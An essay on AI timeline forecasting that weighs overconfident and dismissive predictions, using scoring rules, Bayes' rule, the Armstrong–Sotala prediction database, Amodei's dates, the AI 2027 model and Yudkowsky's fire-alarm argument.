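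People often become overprecise by trusting a model too much. Say a forecaster extrapolates a trend and finds a 90% chance that strong AI arrives in 2027–2030, provided that the trend continues and measures the right thing. She is 60% sure of that, and would otherwise give those years a 20% chance. Her overall probability should be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Publishing 90% would leave out her doubts about the model, which is the mistake Costa objected to.

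### Three forecasters and one score

The logarithmic score shows how much evidence a confident forecast needs. The three invented forecasts below are all for strong AI arriving in 2027–2030. The last three columns give each forecaster's average score for different values of the true chance, which is the probability that a perfect reading of the evidence would give.

| Forecaster | Probability | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't | Average if true chance is 5% | If 30% | If 70% |
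|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −2.19 | −1.64 | −0.76 |
| Broad | 30% | −1.20 | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.61 | −0.95 |
| Dismissive | 1% | −4.61 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −1.39 | −3.23 |

If *p* is the true chance, the confident and broad forecasters do equally well when

*p* × ln(0.9/0.3) = (1 − *p*) × ln(0.7/0.1)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.64. The same calculation for the dismissive and broad forecasters gives *p* ≈ 0.09. So 90% is the better forecast only if the true chance is above about 64%, and 1% is better only if it is below about 9%. Anywhere between, the broad forecaster wins. The woman with the trend model, whose overall probability was 62%, would expect a slightly better score from saying 30% than from saying 90%, though saying 62% would be better still.

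These limits depend somewhat on the scoring rule, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes near-certainty when it is wrong. Under the Brier score the limits are 60% and 15.5%, which is slightly looser for the confident forecast and considerably looser for the dismissive one.

The dismissive forecaster can be on the right side of 50% and still score badly on average. If the true chance of strong AI by the end of 2030 is 30%, she is right to expect that it won't arrive, and it probably won't. But her penalty in the 30% of cases where it does arrive is so large that her average score is more than twice as bad as the broad forecaster's. If 2030 ends without strong AI, however, she will have the best score of the three forecasters, and people will probably congratulate her.

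### Simon's twenty years and the 95 predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He gave no probability, but if he meant 95%, his score is about −3.0, and if he meant certainty, it is minus infinity. Simon knew the field as well as anyone, so his miss is a good reason to be wary of experts' dates, though it is only one forecast and people remember it because it failed.

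A fairer test needs a collection of predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). Ninety-five gave some date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

The midpoint method made the predictions comparable but discarded their width, so the database can't directly show how many forecasters were overprecise. It also exaggerated some differences. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably don't disagree by fifty years, but the method places their predictions that far apart.

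The predictions clustered around 16 to 25 years ahead. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert and 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. A popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove the predictor wrong in mid-career. The data gave little support to another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and AI Impacts, using a cleaned version of the data, found almost no correlation between age and predicted waiting time.

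Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a similar pattern of waiting times to the rest, and suspected that newer predictions shared the old ones' errors. This comparison is weak because the failed predictions could not include the longest waits. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away.

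It is also unclear whether the cluster reflects a bias. If people always say twenty years, most of them must be wrong, since a forecast made in 1970 gives 1990 and one made in 2010 gives 2030. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to show whether the predicted date keeps moving back. The clearest sign of a bias is that all six predictions made before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

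### A misread column

The database became best known for another finding, that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines, and people who wanted to dismiss all forecasts used this conclusion to support their view.

Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2016, showed that the finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. One column in the public data recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with eight possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". No column recorded who was an expert. The entry was "expert authority" for 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 predictions matched the number of supposed non-experts. Sotala thought this must be what had happened, and Armstrong agreed that the finding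 was an error.

"Expert authority" seems to have meant either an expert who gave no reasons or a non-expert who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who supported a date with a model counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and others appeared in both groups because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes didn't. Such duplicates made up only a little over 10% of the data, and Grace thought the label partly tracked expertise. But comparing two groups this mixed could not show whether experts differ from other people.

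Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what each person did for a living.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

After the re-sorting, the groups look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". This removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that the experts are right. People who work on AGI may expect it sooner because they know more, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it soon.

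The error was still being repeated a decade after it was corrected. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* had warned readers by June 2015 that the finding was in doubt, but in 2026 Sarma and colleagues quoted it in their review for RAND as evidence about how well anyone can forecast AGI. Language models drafted most of that review, and human researchers checked the facts. Either could easily make this mistake, because the original paper's abstract still contains the claim. The review's main point about calibration, the lack of AGI forecasts with known outcomes, doesn't depend on the claim.

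The claim that experts know no more than anyone else about when strong AI will arrive can be wrong, even though it sounds modest. Someone who uses it to dismiss an early or late date should meet the same standard of evidence as the person who gave the date.

Armstrong and Sotala had better arguments for doubting experts, and these still hold. One was the lack of feedback, which Muehlhauser also stressed. Another was that some progress comes from "grind", meaning lots of work and money, while some needs a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but it is much harder to predict when an insight will come. A forecaster who extrapolates computing power therefore has to show that no new insight is needed.

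Their example of an unpredictable insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. They thought its age suggested that a solution probably wasn't imminent. In late November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved it. If the report is correct, the example supports their broader point better than they could have expected, because it shows that an insight can arrive early as well as late.

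### Amodei's dates

Amodei is the most prominent recent example of someone giving a confident date. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to arrive in 2026–2027. Weeks later, Anthropic published a statement on the Paris AI summit that gave the date as "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Amodei means his description of such AI as a "country of geniuses" fairly literally. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk to imagine a new country of 10 million people, all Nobel Prize winners in any field.

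He gave three reasons in January 2025. First, developers had found that results on many tasks improve smoothly with more training. He supposed, for example, that a model costing $1 million might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Second, developers keep finding ways to get the same results for less money, and he guessed that the cost fell by a factor of about four each year. In his example, that would add 12 percentage points a year without extra spending. Third, reinforcement learning, a newer method that rewards a model for reaching correct answers, was so cheap at the time that companies could expand it enormously within a couple of years.

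These are good reasons to expect rapid progress but much weaker reasons for a date, because they don't establish how much training it would take to produce a country of geniuses. Amodei wrote that it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, but did not derive those figures. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer pointed out that no publicly known law describes how results improve with reinforcement learning, and Amodei then said that his view of scaling had not changed since 2017. Anthropic may have private evidence on this, but outsiders can't weigh it.

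His later statements moved the date a little and attached conditions to it.

| Written | When he expected it | How he put it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2026–2027 | Most likely |
| February 2025 | 2026 or 2027; by 2030 | Possibly; almost certainly |
| January 2026 | Within 1–2 years, around 2027 | May happen |
| June 2026 | After a year or two more of scaling, so roughly 2027–2028 | Likely, if the scaling laws continue |

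The January 2026 wording comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and the June wording from his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Over 17 months the expected date slipped by about a year, so the remaining wait got shorter, but by less than the time that had passed.

By December 2026 AI has met parts of Amodei's description. If thezvi's report is right, it can help to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Yet thezvi thinks AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November that today's AI cannot build its own successor without people but may be able to in the near future.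 *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, also says this is not yet possible. A country of Nobel laureates could presumably build such a successor, so AI does not yet meet Amodei's definition.

The forecast of 2026–2027 has therefore not failed, though only 2027 remains. It looks better now than many people would have guessed in early 2025, and the AI Futures Project now estimates a roughly even chance of something similar before 2028. It was also the more modest of his claims, because "most likely" may mean only that those years are the peak of a broad distribution.

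He was overprecise in saying "almost certainly no later than 2030". In January 2026 he wrote that if the exponential trend continues, AI cannot be more than a few years from beating humans at essentially everything, but that this continuation "is not certain". Suppose he was 80% sure that the trend would continue, 99% sure of arrival by 2030 if it did, and took "almost certainly" to mean 95%. To reach 95% overall, he would also have to give arrival by 2030 a 79% chance if the trend did not continue. He could avoid this by being nearly sure that the trend would continue, but the evidence in early 2025 did not support that either. If such AI arrives in 2028, his forecast will get an excellent score, but he will still have claimed more than the evidence supported at the time.

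Choices made by Amodei's company, Anthropic, may also make his forecast harder to judge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If strong AI comes later because governments and companies slow it down, nobody will be able to tell clearly whether the original date was wrong.

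### *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* has a year in its title and a technical model behind it that critics could test. In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the part of the model that estimated when AI would match the best human programmers. One method in the model extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

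That 10% matters far more than it seems to. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then all later doublings, however many there are, fit into a limited time:

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth.

| Doublings needed | Horizon grows by a factor of about | Steady doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
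|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 1 million | 80 months | 35 months |
| 30 | 1 billion | 120 months | 38 months |

A forecast that starts from a horizon a million times shorter needs 30 doublings instead of 10. That adds nearly seven years on the steady curve but only one year on the accelerating curve. The date on the accelerating curve therefore hardly depends on how capable AI is now, which ought to be the most important input, and depends almost entirely on an assumption about acceleration that there were too few data to establish. This was one of titotal's main complaints about the model. He also thought its technical detail made the date seem more rigorous than it was.

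Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, acknowledged some mistakes and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that if AI eventually does everything people can do, there will be no task length at which people succeed and AI fails, so its horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This is a good argument that the curve will eventually bend upwards, but it does not show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right rate, and the forecast date depends on both.

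The team also replied, more generally, that *AI 2027* had never been a confident prediction. It described one plausible course of events, set in about the year they thought most likely, and the website said so. Their later medians and the long tail of Kokotajlo's curve support this reply, so the charge of overprecision doesn't hold against the forecasters themselves.

The charge of overconfidence is stronger against the impression that the title gave. A reader who sees a year on the cover, followed by a month-by-month story, will take the year as the forecast. The detail adds to the problem, because each added event makes the whole story less likely but easier to picture. The team had considered a title without a date, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which would have avoided much of the confusion. The year could still turn out to be right.

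### Why early dates reach the public

MIRI warned in a 2013 essay that surveys of conference participants over-represented enthusiasts, probably in part because people who think AI is a century away are less likely to spend a career on it. In AI Impacts' cleaned data, predictions made since 2000 had a median of 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The groups had only 13 and 16 members, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier.

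MIRI also thought that people who expected AI soon were more likely to publish a prediction. AI Impacts looked for this effect by comparing public statements with seven surveys of similar people, who had not volunteered their views. Three of the surveys gave median dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the public statements did, and the other four gave dates close to those in the statements.

AI Impacts estimated from such comparisons that optimism among experts moves median dates earlier by around two decades, and that the choice to speak publicly moves them by less than a decade. Those estimates come from a time when forecasts typically looked decades ahead, so they can't be used to correct a forecast that strong AI is three years away. No one seems to have measured the right correction for current forecasts.

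Financial incentives also favor early dates. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development and help the forecasts come true. They also note that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and a company is worth more if its product may do most cognitive work soon rather than in 2060.

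An early date also strengthens the case for government action. Amodei gave his 2026–2027 forecast in an essay urging the United States to keep advanced chips from China, and a later date would have made the matter less pressing. Critics see a commercial motive even in his calls for restraint. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued after the November essay that regulating frontier laboratories would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers.

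None of this makes the dates wrong, since people with an interest in an early date can also have the best evidence for one. Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its listing that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, and delaying its next model is hard to explain by money alone. The reasonable response is to give less weight to the date and more to reasons an outsider can check, as titotal did with *AI 2027*.

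### The price of a wrong date

The most direct harm from overconfidence in a date is wasted effort. Suppose a funder must choose between a two-year project that helps only if strong AI arrives by 2030 and an equally valuable ten-year project that helps only if it arrives later. At 90% confidence in arrival by 2030, the short project has nine times the expected value of the long one. At 30%, the long project has more than twice the expected value of the short one. A field that believes the 90% figure will stop training students and running long studies, and it can't get those years back if strong AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030.

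Confidence also discourages questions. If everyone in an organisation is sure of 2027, nobody has much reason to study what would make progress stall, and a colleague who raises it may seem not to have understood the situation. As the date approaches, people are also tempted to loosen the definition of strong AI. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) notes that many chief executives have suggested that AGI is already here. Some may sincerely mean a weaker definition, but a forecaster who chooses the definition after seeing the result can always claim to have been right, and so learns nothing from the result.

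People also lose trust when a confidently predicted year passes without strong AI. Most of the failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database came before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, and they probably contributed to that collapse in enthusiasm for the field. Amodei makes a similar complaint about more recent warnings in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was inevitable.

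Overconfidence in a date also damages the credibility of more careful forecasters. A forecaster who gave 2027 a 15% chance will have made no mistake if strong AI doesn't arrive that year, but much of the public won't distinguish her from someone who promised it would. Critics of *AI 2027*'s title said that it won attention now by using up credibility that more careful people would need later.

Defenders of *AI 2027* reply that anyone who believes strong AI may be two years away should say so loudly, so that other people can prepare, and can correct the forecaster if it doesn't happen. They argue that a vague warning about "the coming decades" gives nobody a reason to act this year. Some add that if progress by the end of 2027 is dramatic enough, nobody will mind that the title was off by a year or two, and that if it isn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* would hardly have helped.

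The defenders are right that a vivid date prompts people to act, and a forecaster who hides a sincere belief in an early arrival to protect her reputation isn't being careful. But preparing can be justified with much less than certainty. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. A scenario for strong AI can also motivate preparation while presenting its year as one possibility and stating the probability. A 30% probability would be higher than that of many disasters for which governments already hold exercises.

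## Dismissal for lack of evidence and what it costs

People also make the opposite mistake and give an early arrival of strong AI almost no probability because nobody has shown that it is coming. They usually claim only that there is nothing to take seriously yet, which sounds more modest than naming a year.

In its strongest form, her argument is that machines able to do nearly all cognitive work would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so the claim that they will arrive within ten years is extraordinary and needs strong evidence. She adds that informed people don't agree on any sign that such machines are coming, and that Herbert Simon and many others wrongly announced that AI was close. In her view, the people who worry about it are few, mostly know one another, and may enjoy thinking they live at a turning point in history. Nobody can prepare for every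 disaster that some clever group finds convincing, so she concludes that it is reasonable to ignore this one until a mature field of experts agrees that it is coming. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, describes a skeptic who argues much like this, and says he has sometimes felt the same way.

Most of these premises are at least partly true. But the conclusion also requires that, if strong AI were near, an agreed sign of it would probably have appeared by now.

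### Late forecasts that come with reasons

A person can expect strong AI to arrive late without dismissing the possibility that it arrives early. Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using probabilities of extinction in policy, have also argued that AI will change the world slowly because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to test it, train its staff, decide who is liable for mistakes and redesign its procedures. Where mistakes can kill people, regulators will slow adoption further. Electricity is a good precedent, since American factories took decades to benefit from it.

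This is a strong reason to expect a late date if the event is an effect on the economy. It is a weaker reason if the event is HLMI, since machines might be able to do every task years before hospitals let them. AI companies also face fewer barriers than hospitals to using their own products, and their adoption matters most if AI is to speed up AI research.

Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, argues from what AI still can't do. Today's systems are poor at, for example, staying on course through long projects and learning from experience on the job. Earlier abilities of this size arrived only after enormous increases in computing power, and spending cannot keep growing at the recent rate. If four such abilities were missing and each took three years at the present pace, strong AI would be twelve years away, or more if spending slowed. The count is the weak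 point, because one advance might supply two of the missing abilities, or a fifth might turn up.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. He argues that they learn from text, which carries far less information about the physical world than a small child takes in by looking around, and that they produce answers one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of going wrong, and the model can't recover from an error, then

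P(no error in *n* pieces) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per piece, a 100-piece answer is error-free 90% of the time, a 1,000-piece answer 37% of the time, and a 10,000-piece answer almost never. The formula is correct, but newer models often notice their mistakes and go back to fix them. METR's 50% time horizon has grown about two-hundredfold since GPT-4, which would be hard to explain if errors just accumulated. LeCun's point about the physical world doesn't depend on the formula and is harder to answer, especially for work that involves more than text and code.

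Other people can check all of these arguments. If hospitals and banks handed most of their decisions to AI within two years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about diffusion. If a language model learned a new job over several months as well as a person does, that would count against both Erdil's and LeCun's arguments. None of the arguments makes the chance of an early arrival negligible, and a median of 2045 is compatible with a substantial chance in the 2030s.

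### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule can show how much the lack of an agreed sign should matter. Suppose a forecaster gives strong AI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years. If it is further off than that, she thinks there is a 95% chance of seeing no agreed sign today (the other 5% allows for a false one). Let *s* be the chance of seeing no agreed sign today if strong AI *is* coming within ten years. Then

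P(within ten years | no sign) = 0.3*s* / (0.3*s* + 0.7 × 0.95)

The result depends on *s*, which depends on how much warning there would be. Suppose an unmistakable sign always appears *L* years before strong AI, and that if strong AI arrives within ten years, every date in that decade is equally likely. The sign would already be visible only if arrival were less than *L* years away, and the chance of that is *L*/10. The chance that the sign is not yet visible is therefore *s* = 1 − *L*/10.

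| Warning before arrival | Chance of no sign yet if arrival is within ten years (*s*) | The forecaster's 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 30% |
| 2 years | 80% | 27% |
| 5 years | 50% | 18% |
| 8 years | 20% | 8% |
| 9½ years | 5% | 2% |

If signs of strong AI would appear only two years before it arrives, their absence barely changes the forecast. If they would appear eight years before, their absence is strong evidence against a near arrival, but it still leaves an 8% chance, which is large for something so important. To get down to 1%, the forecaster would have to be about 98% sure that a near arrival would have shown signs by now.

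The figures in the table also depend on everyone recognising the sign. If signs come eight years ahead but people agree on them only half the time, *s* is 60% and the forecast falls only to 21%. So someone who dismisses an early arrival has to claim both that signs come early and that people agree about them, but rarely argues for either.

Someone who remembers Simon's failed prediction can reasonably give new warnings about AI little weight, but past false alarms can't push the probability that strong AI is near below where it started. Suppose the probability that people would be warning about AI is 90% if it is near and 80% if it isn't. Hearing a warning then raises a 30% probability that it is near to only about 33%. The record of past predictions may also be less embarrassing than people remember. Karnofsky cites a review for Open Philanthropy which found that enthusiasm about AI peaked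 between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known predictions of that time contained.

### The fire alarm that may never ring

Yudkowsky (2017) makes the best-known argument that agreed signs of strong AI will not come early, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

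Yudkowsky's explanation is that people look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. Visible smoke is a better reason to believe in a fire than a ringing alarm, which is often false. But the alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for going. He predicts that nothing short of a working AGI will serve as a fire alarm for AI.

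One reason is that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges from what they know themselves. Another is that researchers judge difficulty by their present tools. In 2017, a graduate student could do in a week roughly what the whole research community could barely do with neural networks five years earlier. People at the frontier still found their work hard because companies pay them to do hard things. A third reason is that whenever AI masters a task, critics can say the task was easier than people had thought, which is sometimes true.

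Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named putting away dishes without breaking them, and the other named scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky argues that if the researchers had a model good enough to rule out AGI for decades, they should have had a long list of easier things to rule out for two years. This seems fair, although a person can know that a goal is far off without knowing how much progress toward it two years will bring.

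A reader's comment under the essay gives a simple example of an event with no warning: rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. This takes 20 rolls on average, and just before the 1 appears you still expect to need 20 more. In the table, *s* is the same whether the 1 is near or far, so silence is no evidence either way. Research is not much like a die, because researchers learn from failures, but anyone who relies on silence as evidence has to say how the two differ and by how much.

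### Checking the history

Yudkowsky supports his claim with cases in which insiders thought a technology was decades away shortly before it arrived. The cases are mostly accurate but need some corrections.

In 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. The first powered flight came two years after that conversation. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives Wilbur's prediction as a thousand years. It also quotes a 1903 *New York Times* article, published about two months before the Wrights flew, that put a working flying machine one to ten million years away. The article based that figure on the evolution of birds' wings, and seems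 to have been written more to mock the inventors than to make a forecast.

The nuclear example is better documented. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, three years before Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) recounts the conversation he and fellow physicist Isidor Rabi had with Fermi. Szilard wanted to keep the idea secret, and Fermi's first reply was "Nuts!" When Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when pressed, put it at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

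So Fermi gave it a 10% chance, and he changed his mind quickly. Within weeks he had set up an experiment to look for the neutrons a chain reaction would need, and by the summer he and Szilard were testing whether uranium and water could sustain one. The physicist Herbert Anderson, who worked on the reactor, dates its first chain reaction to 2 December 1942, nearly four years after the conversation. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years off, but says he has lost the reference.

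Even Szilard, who understood the chain reaction best, gave up on it just as the missing piece appeared. He had thought of it years before anyone else and had applied for a patent. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that German chemists had split uranium, and he cancelled the letter.

Yudkowsky also cites Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford stressed that he was talking about the means and knowledge of the time. This qualification makes him less foolish, and it supports Yudkowsky's argument because people took a description of current tools as a forecast.

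These cases show that experts may see no route to a technology shortly before it works, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them for their outcome. One could make an equally good list of technologies that experts thought were close and that never came. Yudkowsky accepts part of this, noting that people also said "fifty years" when the event really was fifty years off. His point is that they felt the same way whether it was that far off or close.

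### Objections to the argument

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) agrees that AI will probably have no fire alarm but doubts that other dangers have one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks real alarms work mostly because they wake people up, because the noise is unbearable, or because somebody in authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave. People have acted without such an alarm on climate change, the hole in the ozone layer and the risks of genetic engineering, usually after a few of them worried early and others slowly joined in. A reader of the essay replied that alarms may well be rare for most dangers, and that their rarity is the problem.

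If Grace is right, the kind of alarm people are waiting for almost never comes in any field. But Yudkowsky's picture of a public that stays passive until the end is also too bleak, because concern can grow gradually.

A more serious objection is that the argument could justify any worry. Someone who expects an alien invasion can also say that there will be no agreed sign beforehand. Grace lists other worries that people may be too embarrassed to take seriously, including soil loss, chemicals in paint, spiders, and politicians who drink the blood of children. Fear of embarrassment could be suppressing concern about all of them, so it doesn't help anyone work out which are real. She concludes that someone who previously thought they should do nothing about AI shouldn't start acting just because there is no alarm.

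Bayes' rule shows why that is right. If silence is equally likely whether or not the danger is near, it doesn't change the probability of the danger. The probability of an alien invasion stays tiny, and the probability of strong AI within ten years stays at something like 30%, an estimate based on trends in computing power and measured ability. Yudkowsky's argument removes a reason for ignoring that estimate but doesn't support the estimate itself.

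### Whether 2025 and 2026 brought the sign

Yudkowsky made two predictions that people can now start to check. One was that people would not generally agree that any sign meant AGI was near. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an undated explanation of his idea, gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, if people agreed on what it meant. AI reached that standard in July 2025, and people did not agree on what it meant, just as they had not when AI mastered chess and Go.

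Later developments have also not produced a sign that nearly everyone accepts. The *Nature* article that called current systems AGI did not settle the matter, and neither did the news that Anthropic's model writes most of the company's merged code. The researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 were still divided over whether AGI already existed, and serious forecasts ranged from 2027 to the 2050s.

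Yudkowsky's other prediction was that, because people fear looking foolish, it might become respectable to say AGI was ten years away only very shortly before it arrived. By late 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were openly giving dates of a few years, and nobody risks their career by agreeing with them. Perhaps AGI is very near, or perhaps he overestimated the embarrassment. The second explanation fits the timing somewhat better, because the change began years ago and came gradually, as Grace expected. He also wrote that an AI's conversation would impress researchers only once it was already an AGI. A reader later commented under his essay that ChatGPT seems pretty smart in conversation, yet most people still don't call the version that first impressed them an AGI.

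People who dismiss an early arrival of strong AI tend to mistake the lack of an agreed sign for a lack of evidence. In 2026 there are many disputed signs, and a forecaster has to weigh each by how much more likely it would be if strong AI were near than if it were far off. Disagreement about METR's time horizons, for example, doesn't reduce their weight to zero.

### Forecasts that came too late

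Early failed predictions, such as Simon's, are famous, but experts have also erred by expecting too little. David Levy's 1989 survey on computer chess is a good example because the event was clearly defined and its date is known. The program Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997. MIRI lists all the participants' answers.

| Answer | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 13 |
| 1997 (correct) | 1 |
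| 1998–2009 | 17 |
| 2010–2056 | 11 |
| Never | 1 |

Twenty-nine of the 43 were too late, counting the one who said "never", and a quarter of the group were too late by at least 13 years. But 13 were too early, so the group's error was partly due to scatter.

More recent forecasts have leaned more strongly toward underestimating progress. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that superforecasters (people who consistently do well in forecasting tournaments) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Since AI did so, their forecast gets a logarithmic score of −3.8, compared with −0.7 for a forecast of 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. This makes the panel's median AGI date of 2050 look a little late, though nobody can say by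 how much.

Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI from 2049 to 2037 between 2021 and 2022, and to 2033 by 2023. But their forecast was still about 2033 in early 2026, after three years of rapid progress, so forecasts don't always move earlier. Late forecasts can also be right. In a 1973 survey that MIRI describes, experts were asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, and their most common answer, "more than 50 years", proved correct.

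It is tempting to subtract the size of a benchmark surprise from the date of strong AI, but that works only if both depend on the same thing. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected Olympiad gold in 2030 and strong AI in 2050. Gold came in 2025, after three years when she had expected eight. She could explain this in at least three ways:

- All AI progress is faster than she thought, in the ratio of eight to three. The 28 years to strong AI shrink to 10.5, and it arrives in about 2032.
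- AI had a head start of five years that she hadn't noticed, but the remaining steps will take as long as she thought. Strong AI arrives in 2045.
- Olympiad problems are easier for machines than she thought, and nothing else has changed. Strong AI still arrives in 2050.

She can't tell from the result alone which explanation is right. Yudkowsky gives a reason to take the last one seriously. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimate, because a simple trick is enough to do them. He thinks we mostly learned from Deep Blue that chess doesn't need general intelligence. AlphaGo, which mastered Go in 2016, relied on more general methods and was better evidence of progress. Anyone who had predicted strong AI a few years after 1997 because computers had mastered chess early would have been wrong by decades.

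A series of surprises across unrelated tasks would be more informative. Each surprise might have its own explanation, but the more there are, the less likely it is that every task happened to be easy.

### Who has to prove what

Giving strong AI only a 1% chance of arriving within ten years is a strong claim about a technology nobody understands well. People who demand extraordinary evidence only for an early arrival overlook this. Davidson's framework showed that the decades of failure alone don't justify a probability that low, so anyone who holds it needs other evidence.

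Karnofsky concedes that no field of experts supports forecasts of transformative AI. The question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and no job or degree covers them all. He would not leave it to AI researchers. They are good at building systems, but he compares asking them to date transformative AI to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Technical reviewers disagreed with some points in the reports he relied on, but did not find that the reports contradicted a settled expert view.

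He gives three reasons for not waiting until there is a consensus. A field could take decades to mature, and by then it might be too late to use its advice. A claim that people take seriously attracts better criticism than one they ignore, so even a skeptic who wants it refuted should want it discussed. And someone who ignores every idea without a consensus behind it will never be among the first to act on an important one.

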